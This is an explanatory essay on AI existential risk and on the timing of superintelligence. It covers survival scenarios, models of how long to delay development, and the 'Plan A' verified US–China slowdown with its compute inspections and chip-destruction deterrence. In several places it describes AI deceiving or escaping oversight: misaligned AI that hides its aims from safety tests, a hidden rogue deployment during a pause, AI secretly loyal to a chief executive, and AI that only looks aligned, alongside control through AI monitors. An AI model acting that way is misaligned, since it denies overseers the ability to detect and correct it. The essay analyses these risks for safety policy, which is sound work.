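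People would still have votes and property, at least at first, and they could use AI advisers to spot the problem and propose new rules. But each step might look harmless or profitable until people no longer had the power to reverse the process. Nobody has seen an economy that needs almost no human workers, so the evidence is mostly analogy with past institutions. The argument still matters here because this danger could grow after the technical problem of alignment has been solved.

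New weapons could also keep the risk high. Rethink Priorities says that a world with advanced AI would need technology to favour defence, or AI that stopped people from using the most dangerous weapons. AI might speed up bioengineering more than it improved the defences against it. If the number of dangerous technologies is finite, people will eventually stop discovering new ones, but nobody knows how many remain. Even then, existing weapons would stay dangerous for as long as someone could build them.

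The stability Shulman hopes for could preserve a bad political order as well as a good one. AI police that can enforce a peace treaty for billions of years could enforce a dictator's orders for just as long. In that case, the yearly risk of a new existential catastrophe might be very low, but only because one had already happened. Low violence or long stability would therefore not prove that humanity had come through safely.

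Shulman expects the world to move between situations until it reaches one that lasts. Suppose that in each century there is a 10% chance of settling into a good order and a 5% chance of extinction or a permanent bad order. The world then has a two-thirds chance of ending in the good order (10 / 15). If both chances were ten times smaller, the process would take longer but the odds would be the same. Making the world more stable helps only if it makes good outcomes more likely relative to bad ones.

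### Which forms of survival last?

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could still exist in a few thousand years. In a technical plateau, nobody can build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban such AI. Under alignment, such AI exists but has no aims that would lead it to destroy humanity. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any AI that has such aims.

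A technical plateau would last if it came from a law of nature. But most proposed barriers, such as a shortage of training data or weaknesses in language models, are problems researchers could solve. Cappelen and colleagues think these barriers matter more over the next few decades than over the next few thousand years. Even a plateau below superintelligence might not be safe, because millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the world's weapons.

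One advantage of a ban is that nobody has to control a superintelligence. The paper suggests that people might agree to a ban after careful reflection, after future AI systems persuade them, or after an accident. The airship industry never recovered from the *Hindenburg* disaster, but no such reaction has held back a technology for a thousand years. Every later generation would have to keep the ban, including people who remembered no accident and wanted the benefits of AI. A safety measure that prevents a small disaster could also remove the reason for a ban that would have prevented a much larger one.

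Alignment requires less than moral perfection. People could survive alongside an AI that cared only about mathematics and left them alone. But that AI would be useless to its developers, who would then build AI they could put to work. Cappelen and colleagues therefore doubt that AI systems would remain harmlessly indifferent to people. They also expect AI systems and people to compete for resources and control.

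Their definition of survival includes worlds in which AI systems govern humanity but leave people free in their personal lives. Some of these worlds might last a very long time, because the AI would be too powerful for people to threaten. Whether they count as existential catastrophes depends on whether losing political control is a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so two researchers could predict the same outcome and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

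Oversight must meet the hardest standard. For humanity to have a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years, the average risk could be no more than about 1 in 28,500 a year. Human supervisors make mistakes, shutdown switches fail, and new AI abilities may appear before the methods for controlling them. AI could help improve those methods, but Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall behind sometimes. If one year in a hundred carried a 10% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of lasting 3,000 years would be only 4%.

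Humanity needs only one of these four safeguards to work. If each has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But a safeguard might work at first and fail later. If each has a 50% chance of working and then a 50% chance of lasting, it provides permanent safety only 25% of the time, and the risk rises to 32%. This calculation applies only if the next safeguard is still available when one fails, as it would be if a ban collapsed after researchers had used the time to solve alignment. If the first failure were fatal, the risk would be higher.

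## Does going slower lower the total risk?

Slowing AI down lowers the total risk if each year of delay reduces the risk from the transition to superintelligence by more than it adds in background risk, such as the risk of nuclear war or engineered viruses. Delay reduces the transition risk only if people use the time to solve technical problems or build safeguards.

### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose that creating superintelligence today carries a 30% risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety work shrinks this transition risk to 0.3 × e^(−T/10) after a delay of T years. Waiting carries a background risk of 0.2% a year, which ends if the transition goes well. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the transition, so:

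total risk = 1 − e^(−0.002T) × (1 − 0.3 × e^(−T/10))

The total risk is 30% with no delay and 12.8% with a ten-year delay. It is lowest, at 7.2%, with a delay of about 27 years. With a 50-year delay, the transition risk is almost zero, but the background risk has built up and the total is back to 9.7%.

The best time to stop waiting is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of surviving the transition by the same proportion as another year of waiting would lower the chance of reaching it. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

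| Change to the model | Total risk after 10 years | Best delay | Total risk at best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 27 years | 7.2% |
| Waiting costs 2% a year | 27.2% | 6 years | 25.9% |
| Transition risk starts at 10% | 5.6% | 16 years | 5.1% |
| Safety work can't remove a third of the transition risk | 19.0% | 24 years | 15.9% |
| Safety work is half as fast | 19.8% | 41 years | 11.4% |
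| Safety work is ten times slower | 28.6% | 59 years | 25.9% |
| Safety work achieves nothing | 31.4% | None | 30% |

The effect of a delay depends mostly on what people do with the time. A ten-year delay cuts the risk by more than half if safety work goes as assumed, but raises it slightly if that work achieves nothing. Making safety work ten times slower raises the lowest achievable risk to 25.9%, as does making waiting ten times more harmful.

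Real progress may be less smooth. If alignment depends on an idea that researchers will need 15 years to find, a ten-year delay might barely lower the risk of misalignment, while a 20-year delay might remove almost all of it.

### What does a year of waiting cost?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. He uses Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics to put the background risk at 0.003% a year. A year of research would then remove about 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds, and humanity could wait a thousand years with little added risk. The one-point figure is very uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, research would still remove much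 more risk than waiting adds.

The case for hurrying is stronger when it also counts the risks from technologies that nobody has built yet. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to a risk of about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If aligned superintelligence came first, it might prevent these other dangers.

Suppose the risk from AI is 10% and the risk from the other technologies is 8%. The combined risk is 17.2% if humanity faces both, but only 10% if AI comes first and removes the other risk. Rushing AI therefore lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI stays below 17.2%. McAleese warns that the research time lost by rushing could cancel the benefit.

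He prefers what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If governments restrained the riskiest work in synthetic biology and paid for better vaccines, they could delay AI without leaving people as exposed to engineered pandemics. This would take a lot of coordination, though governments may find it easier to agree on vaccines than on AI.

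### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster progress can lower cumulative risk when the danger comes from a society's level of technology. Suppose a society can make deadly pathogens but has no good defence, and its hazard rate is 1% a year. If this stage lasts 20 years, it adds 0.2 to their measure of cumulative risk. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 10 years and adds 0.1. Faster progress may therefore raise the risk in the next few years, because the dangerous stage starts sooner, but still lower the total.

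Good policy strengthens this result, since societies spend more on safety when they are richer or expect to be. But the result can reverse if safeguards improve at a fixed pace while technology speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. The second case may describe AI better, because treaties and laws take time to negotiate however fast the technology moves.

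Transition risk can reverse the result too. In the paper's model, its hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the total risk of a given advance by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed makes no direct difference, because the hazard rate doubles but applies for half as long. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. A value above 1 is plausible for AI if developers who hurry train each new system before they understand the last one. Nobody has measured ζ, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

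In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As summarized in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If AI made everyone ten times richer but their lives only 20% better, the largest risk worth taking would be about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). If the same wealth made their lives twice as good, it would be 50%.

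Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone who already has plenty of money gains little from more, but may still value extra years of life highly.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's paper is about those extra years. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

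He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If AI cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now would give people longer lives on average than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

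These limits compare launching now with never launching. When people can also choose to wait, Bostrom calculates the best delay as:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of a launch today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If people have 40 years left on average, m₀ is 2.5%, more than 800 times McAleese's background risk. With the illustrative model's rate of safety progress and its 30% risk, the formula gives a best delay of 4.3 years instead of 27. Almost all the difference comes from counting each person's ordinary death as a downside of waiting.

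*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many other combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

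Each year the risk falls by a percentage of its current level, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace, because researchers soon finish most of it if it moves fast, and too many people die waiting if it moves slowly.

Some of these results depend heavily on Bostrom's other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again, and if extra years of life have diminishing value as well, the best delay is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay stays between 6.7 and 11.3 years under the same changes.

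The most common objection is that people care about more than their own lifespans. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, says people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people may want their parents to live longer too, which is a reason to hurry. He also says he is only working out what the paper's moral view implies, not defending it as the whole truth. The paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In 2003, he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it lowered existential risk.

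Other commenters say the paper leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under people who control the AI, and gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make a longer delay reasonable. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

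The deaths are a real harm of delay, but they don't add up to an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should count the harm of waiting roughly as McAleese does, and someone who cares only about people alive today should count it more as Bostrom does. These two people could agree on every fact about AI and still prefer delays that differ by decades.

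People who build AI may be more impatient than humanity as a whole. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a few percent risk from AI, and that selfish developers who want to survive should accept even more. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch earlier, which would offset some of the safety gained.

### Reasons not to wait too long

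Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks superintelligence should be delayed for years, but for decades at most. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), his essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, gives four reasons.

His biggest worry is that the agreement would collapse. The START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement had a 5% chance of failing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 25% chance of lasting the 27 years that are optimal in the illustrative model.

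Alexander writes that if people do nothing for fifty years and the deal then collapses, they will be back where they started. That is true if they waste the time, but if they spend it on safety research, they will still have the results when the deal fails. A collapse could still be worse than never having had a deal if each country has built up a compute overhang and rushes to use it.

The next danger is a covert project. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing AI chips. If a country hid the other 1.5% and used them to develop military AI, he says it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. It could put all the hidden chips into one project while the countries that kept the agreement held back. A limit that was safe for the first ten years might therefore become dangerous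 if it lasted 20.

Training dangerous AI also takes fewer chips each year. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain in software efficiency that Tadepalli uses, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about ten after a decade. Inspectors can find a data centre the size of a town, but they can't search every university and office for ten chips. An agreement that restricted AI research would slow this trend, because researchers discover many efficient methods through large experiments. Alexander thinks that stopping it might require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth.

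Alexander's last reason to limit the delay is that other dangers go unsolved while people wait. He names nuclear war, engineered pandemics, falling birth rates and failing political systems, among others. As alignment research lowers the risk from AI and these other risks grow, further delay eventually does more harm than good. He isn't very worried about these other risks over the next five years, and he thinks they allow a slightly longer delay than his other three reasons do.

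Waiting can also go on too long because nobody wants to be the one who ends it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, leaders may find one more reason to wait, and their successors may do the same. Competition makes this unlikely while several countries could build superintelligence, but a single international body with full control might postpone the launch forever.

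### Early or late?

A pause is probably most useful once developers have a very powerful system but have not yet put it into wide use. Safety researchers can then test that system directly and get its help with their research, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing which results will carry over.

Bostrom models safety progress as a burst that gradually fades. In one of his scenarios, AI risk falls at 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk started at 20%, it would be 13.9% after 3.6 months, 10.5% after 1.3 years and 8.1% after 6.3 years. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. A pause of the same length before the system exists, with risk falling at 5% a year, would lower the risk only from 20% to 18.7%.

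In Bostrom's model, if people could control the whole schedule, it would often be best to build the system quickly and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes the rates of safety progress, so the model illustrates why a late pause could be better but doesn't show that the burst of safety progress would happen.

Developers could use safety tests to decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They would be even less useful against a misaligned AI that was hiding its aims.

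A late pause also carries a danger that the model leaves out. Bostrom assumes that a catastrophe can happen only when developers launch the system, but an AI already doing a company's research might start a hidden rogue deployment during the pause. Developers therefore need to pause while they can still contain the system, and they may not know when they will lose that ability.

A pause also has to be feasible. A leading company can pause alone only until its competitors catch up, and Bostrom says current leads last a few months. A four-month lead would just cover the 3.6 months of fastest safety progress in his scenario. Continuing for the remaining year of the best pause would require an agreement or a government order.

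Governments would have to prepare for that in advance, because they can't negotiate a treaty and train inspectors in four months. An early slowdown could give them time to prepare, even if researchers learned little about alignment during it. It could also backfire. Bostrom warns that people might decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. He also warns that a national security exemption might move the work into secret military projects.

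Alexander also favours a late pause, but a much longer one. He would pause once AI reaches around the level of top human geniuses and spend about ten years using it to solve alignment. He can accept such a long pause partly because he expects AI at that level to cure many diseases, so people would not have to wait for superintelligence to get the medical benefits.

Bostrom's model supports this reasoning. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years at present death rates. If the death rate fell during the pause to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years for people who discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months if the world became more dangerous and the death rate doubled.

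## How would a verified slowdown lasting a decade work?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a detailed proposal for the kind of long, late pause that Alexander favours. The group calls it Plan A and presents it in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the US and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The slowdown is "verified" because each country can check whether the other is keeping to the limits. The group recommends Plan A but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. But most of the story after the deal is the group's forecast of what would follow.

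### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 American election, and the US and China make their deal the next year. Companies stop training new AI for about six months while the two governments set up inspections. Training then resumes under a limit on how capable new systems may be. According to *Introducing Plan A*, both countries raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, and existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep building the systems.

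AI reaches top-expert level in the mid-2030s, and the governments stop raising the limit. Companies can still run more copies of the systems they have, and researchers use many of them for alignment research. The pause has no fixed end, but in the story it lasts until about 2040, when people trust AI enough to give it the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander writes that the explosion comes so soon only to suit the story, and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should give them that time.

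Daily life changes very fast during this slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the number of AI workers could double once or twice a year, because factories could make chips and robots at that rate. Economic growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments then cap chips and robots to hold growth to about one doubling a year, and share the income from the permits with the public as a "citizens' dividend". Without the caps, uneven growth could start another arms race. In Alexander's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow ninefold in ten years.

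The group's November forecast has a superhuman AI researcher arriving about two years before the story's deal, so the story's dates already look late. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, so even if engineers had started in July 2026, it might not have been ready until mid-2028.

### The four principles

The first principle is to buy time. Governments would ban intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that AI kept improving at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades.

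The second is what Kokotajlo calls total research transparency. Companies would publish what happens in the data centres where they train AI, including the design of each system, how they trained it and what they did to align it. Customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on a food packet. Outsiders could see which behaviour the training had rewarded, so they would no longer have to take a company's word that its AI was honest. They could also check whether the AI was secretly loyal to a chief executive or a president.

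The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries have systems of similar ability. This would mostly follow from the first two principles, since competitors could copy published methods and nobody could use an intelligence explosion to pull ahead. Spreading AI widely is the plan's main protection against a small group seizing power.

The last principle is to keep progress reversible. Under the deal, countries would keep building data centres but not use them at full speed for AI research. This would create a compute overhang, a stock of restricted computing power that would make AI progress much faster if the limits ended. If the deal collapsed, each side would therefore destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began.

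### Finding the chips

Plan A focuses on compute, which inspectors can count. Only a few companies own large amounts of it, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. Few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so governments could order those companies to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check compliance. Investigators would trace older chips through sales records. Owners would then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres open to inspectors from the other country.

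Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress, with the rest in laptops, small companies' servers and the like. Alexander concludes from the estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips that the US could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection. This doesn't follow if the estimate is a share of the world's chips. China has about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so if all of the missing 1.5% were in China, the US would have lost track of almost a fifth of China's chips.

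Smuggling makes this a practical problem. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Kokotajlo worries that China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove its good faith, because its government doesn't know where the chips are. He wants the US to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

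The plan describes how China might cheat by hiding a data centre under a hydroelectric power station. The site would hold about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled by 2025. In the plan's story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the secret site has 0.25% of the total. Investigators might miss 1.5%, which is six times as much.

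Even that might not be enough to overtake everyone else. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion would go about five times as fast with ten times the compute, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson. The missing 1.5% is about one sixty-sixth of the rest, so by this rule an explosion that would take a year on the declared chips would take about 19 years on the hidden ones. This is consistent with Alexander's estimate of more than a decade, especially as a secret project could save time by using other people's discoveries.

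Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a secret project could reach superintelligence within two years should be even more worried about the present. If so little compute were enough, a leading company could get there in a few months.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they also have to find out what its chips are doing. They could use security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices or their own staff on site. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

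The hardest part may be the first six months, when training would halt. In *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan, hardlyworking1 expects governments to enforce the halt by checking that chips are only serving customers and not training models, but the same chips can do both. An inspector might rerun a sample of a model's answers elsewhere to see whether they match, but according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, researchers have not yet demonstrated a quick method that is reliable enough.

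Alexander calls the agreement "trustless", because each side could rely on it while expecting the other to cheat. Friedman disagrees, arguing in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other country's first declaration of its chips, and trust that the other wasn't using inspections to spy. He also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring hasn't begun or is behind schedule.

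Friedman's second objection is more urgent, because a deal can survive some mistrust but can't start without verification equipment. Engineers could solve this with money and time, and Kokotajlo wants companies to set up divisions to work on it now. Some problems would remain even then. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. Plan A mostly avoids these obstacles by regulating the data centres that train AI.

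Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditors would probably be enough for the training sites, but he insisted on publishing everything. A company audited once a month could break the rules between visits, and an auditor might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. If the records appeared online as the work happened, competitors and foreign governments could examine them immediately. He accepts that companies would dislike this and thinks publication may be the part of the plan least likely to happen, though he would still be very happy with strong auditing.

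### Does open research help cheats?

Publishing research also gives a secret project the world's best methods. In Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A cheating country could use the forbidden ones immediately. If a forbidden method made AI training ten times more efficient, hidden chips amounting to 1.5% of the world's compute could do the work of about 15%, while everyone who obeyed the rules would gain nothing from the method.

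To guard against secret projects, the plan has the open projects get most of their progress from more chips, which a secret project can't copy, and discover fewer new algorithms. The open projects can also speed up a little to stay ahead, but Kokotajlo warns against speeding up too much, because a secret project would probably take many of its ideas from them. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work well only on a very large scale, or only on the open projects' own hardware.

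A secret project might also find a far more efficient design by itself. In a LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one reader asked whether such a project could build something more like a human brain. Someone replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute have been rare, and that Plan A gives no obvious reason to expect more of them. That seems right for the first few years. But billions of expert-level AI workers would be available to the world by the mid-2030s, and if even a small number helped a secret project, the past rarity of such breakthroughs would be weak evidence that they will stay rare.

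### Why stop at top-expert level?

The authors think AI at this level would be useful enough to transform the economy and help with alignment, but still weak enough for people to contain. Their safety case relies on control, which means limiting what an AI can do even if it has aims of its own, so it doesn't require the first such systems to be aligned. Companies would keep the systems in secure data centres, where AI from other companies would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams would continually try to defeat these protections, and the companies would fix any weaknesses those teams found.

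Researchers would then have several years to make the systems trustworthy. They could, for example, remove tasks that reward cheating, or start again with a design that was easier to understand. Kokotajlo hopes this would produce AI that was honest in ordinary circumstances, though nobody could prove that it would stay honest in new ones. Very large numbers of these systems could then work on a stronger solution, perhaps a new kind of AI with mathematical proofs about its behaviour.

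The weakest step comes early. Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect decision-makers to approve AI that only looks aligned, long before they have honest AI researchers to help them. He answers that governments could extend the pause until the problem is solved. But an unlimited pause doesn't help people who wrongly believe they have solved it. Monitoring gives them a better chance of discovering the mistake than they would have in a race, provided the monitors still work.

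### Mutually assured compute destruction

As a last line of defence, the plan would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for deterrence through sabotage. In Plan A, however, the two countries would agree to the arrangement in advance and design their data centres to allow it.

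Kokotajlo would do this in two ways. New American chips could be built to shut down unless China regularly sent them a coded message, and new Chinese chips could depend on messages from the US in the same way. Because a government might fear that its rival had found a way around this, each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach. The US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and the staff would probably destroy the chips before they were captured.

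This would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington. The host countries would take a risk, but Kokotajlo thinks some would welcome the money and influence. If Canada refused, China could look for another host.

Both sides would keep the chips they had before the deal. If the deal went as planned until it collapsed, they would have about as much compute as they started with, but several more years of knowledge about how to use it.

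### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with buildings made of tinder. The extra compute would be useful during the pause, but if the deal collapsed and the chips survived, it would make an intelligence explosion much faster.

His calculation starts from the AI Futures Project's own figures. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it by roughly 100. Slower growth then multiplies it by another 100 by 2040, for a total of 10,000. Each tenfold increase makes an explosion five times faster:

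2033: 100 = 10², so 5² = 25 times faster

2040: 10,000 = 10⁴, so 5⁴ = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These estimates depend on the figure of five, which comes from models of an event that nobody has seen. The next table shows how the times change if extra compute matters less, and applies each figure to a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute. All times assume an explosion that would take a year with the compute available in 2030.

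| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Secret project with 1.5% of the 2030 compute | Collapse in 2033 | Collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 years | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3 times | 7 years | 6 weeks | 4.5 days |
| 5 times | 19 years | 15 days | 14 hours |

The plan faces one of two dangers, depending on how much compute matters. If it matters a great deal, the overhang is dangerous, though a secret project would be slow. If it matters less, a secret project could succeed within a few years, though the overhang is less alarming. The shortest time estimates are also the least reliable, because some research steps may take days or weeks no matter how many chips are available.

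Almost all of the world's compute would have to be destroyed. If 1% of the compute in 2040 survived, that would still be 100 times the amount in 2030, and an intelligence explosion could go 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal.

The overhang also makes the deal less stable. More countries and companies would have enough compute for a very fast intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to start one first. How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. Davidson notes that if the default path is 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to prevent.

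### Would anyone press the button?

For the threat to work, a country would have to notice a violation, destroy the data centres in time and be willing to do it. Detecting the violation and destroying the data centres in time are difficult if an intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less. A cheating country might spend those days copying its new AI to a safe place and sending troops to protect its data centres. To speed up detection, Kokotajlo again proposes publishing research records in real time, but this works only while the records are genuine.

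Davidson is most worried about whether countries would be willing to enforce the deal. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation. Under a slowdown agreement, the expectation of retaliation discourages the country that is supposed to enforce it. If the US broke the agreement and China destroyed American data centres in response, the US would destroy China's. China might prefer to keep its economy running and risk an AI race.

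Suppose a government would lose a share L of everything it values if both sides' data centres were destroyed, and would lose all of it if the other country's AI project ended in disaster. It should destroy the data centres only if it thinks the chance of disaster is greater than L. A moderate risk is enough if L is 20%, but if L is 70% the government should tolerate quite a large one. L would rise every year as the economy came to depend more on AI, so the threat to destroy the data centres would become less believable as the overhang grew.

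Davidson argues that the attacker would have to destroy the factories that make chips and robots as well as the data centres, because the factories could quickly replace whatever was lost. This might mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the story, it has a bit more than half as much compute as the US by 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both went back to their older chips.

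Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be enormous and thinks they should be, since nobody should destroy data centres over a tariff. If a country did something worrying but not terrifying, others could apply ordinary diplomatic pressure. He also accepts that a future American president might announce a safe route to superintelligence and that other countries might be too afraid of the economic damage to stop it. In his view, their restraint would show that they didn't think the risk was very high, and the world would still have had several more years to prepare.

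This reply is only partly convincing. Governments could hold back because they had misjudged the danger, or because their leaders cared more about an immediate recession than a possible catastrophe. The extra years would still help, but might not make up for an explosion that lasted days.

Davidson suggests that countries could program very reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres automatically after a violation. This would make the threat much more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone could intervene. He adds that the arrangement gets more complicated when a third power catches up. If Europe put some of its data centres within America's reach and some within China's, neither country alone could stop Europe, and Europe and China together could start an intelligence explosion that the US could not stop.

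### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, companies would have no stock of unused chips and would need years to build one.

Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" but gives several reasons for preferring Plan A. Governments can destroy chips, but they can't make people forget an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of a familiar kind. Spare compute would also let companies use safer but less efficient designs. If a system that reasons in readable English needed ten times the compute of one that didn't, a company with growing data centres could have enough to run it within a year or two.

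Davidson accepts that last advantage and calls it "a big deal". He also admits that software discoveries are more likely than chips to leak to a secret project. His strongest argument is for trying a ban on new hardware first, because governments could lift it later if they found they needed more compute for safety. If they started by building thousands of data centres and the destruction scheme turned out not to work, they would find it very hard to get rid of the data centres.

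That argument is persuasive as long as nobody has tested the destruction scheme. It is weaker if software-led progress would produce something dangerous in the first few years, because nobody could reverse that either. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer overall, though he leans towards starting with software.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies while the others watch, and there is no world regulator. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing AI that learns much faster on the job but makes many alignment methods useless. If the Chinese regulator approved the AI and the US objected, the two governments would argue. The US could threaten tariffs or other penalties and, as a last resort, destroy China's new data centres.

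The plan leaves out a lot of procedure. Friedman lists what countries would have to trust, including rules for classifying research, standards of evidence and bodies to settle disputes. Without these, every serious disagreement becomes a test of how much pressure each side can apply. Kokotajlo concedes that the plan covers only superficially how much power each country would have. It also leaves open exactly who would be able to destroy whose data centres, and he thinks negotiations could plausibly fail over that question.

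He prefers continuous cooperation to a finished treaty. During the Second World War, American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though their governments distrusted each other and the Soviet Union was spying on the American bomb project. Hundreds of officials on each side could likewise deal with problems as they arose. Such cooperation can adapt to new technology better than a fixed treaty can, but the wartime allies had a visible common enemy, and their alliance ended soon after the war did.

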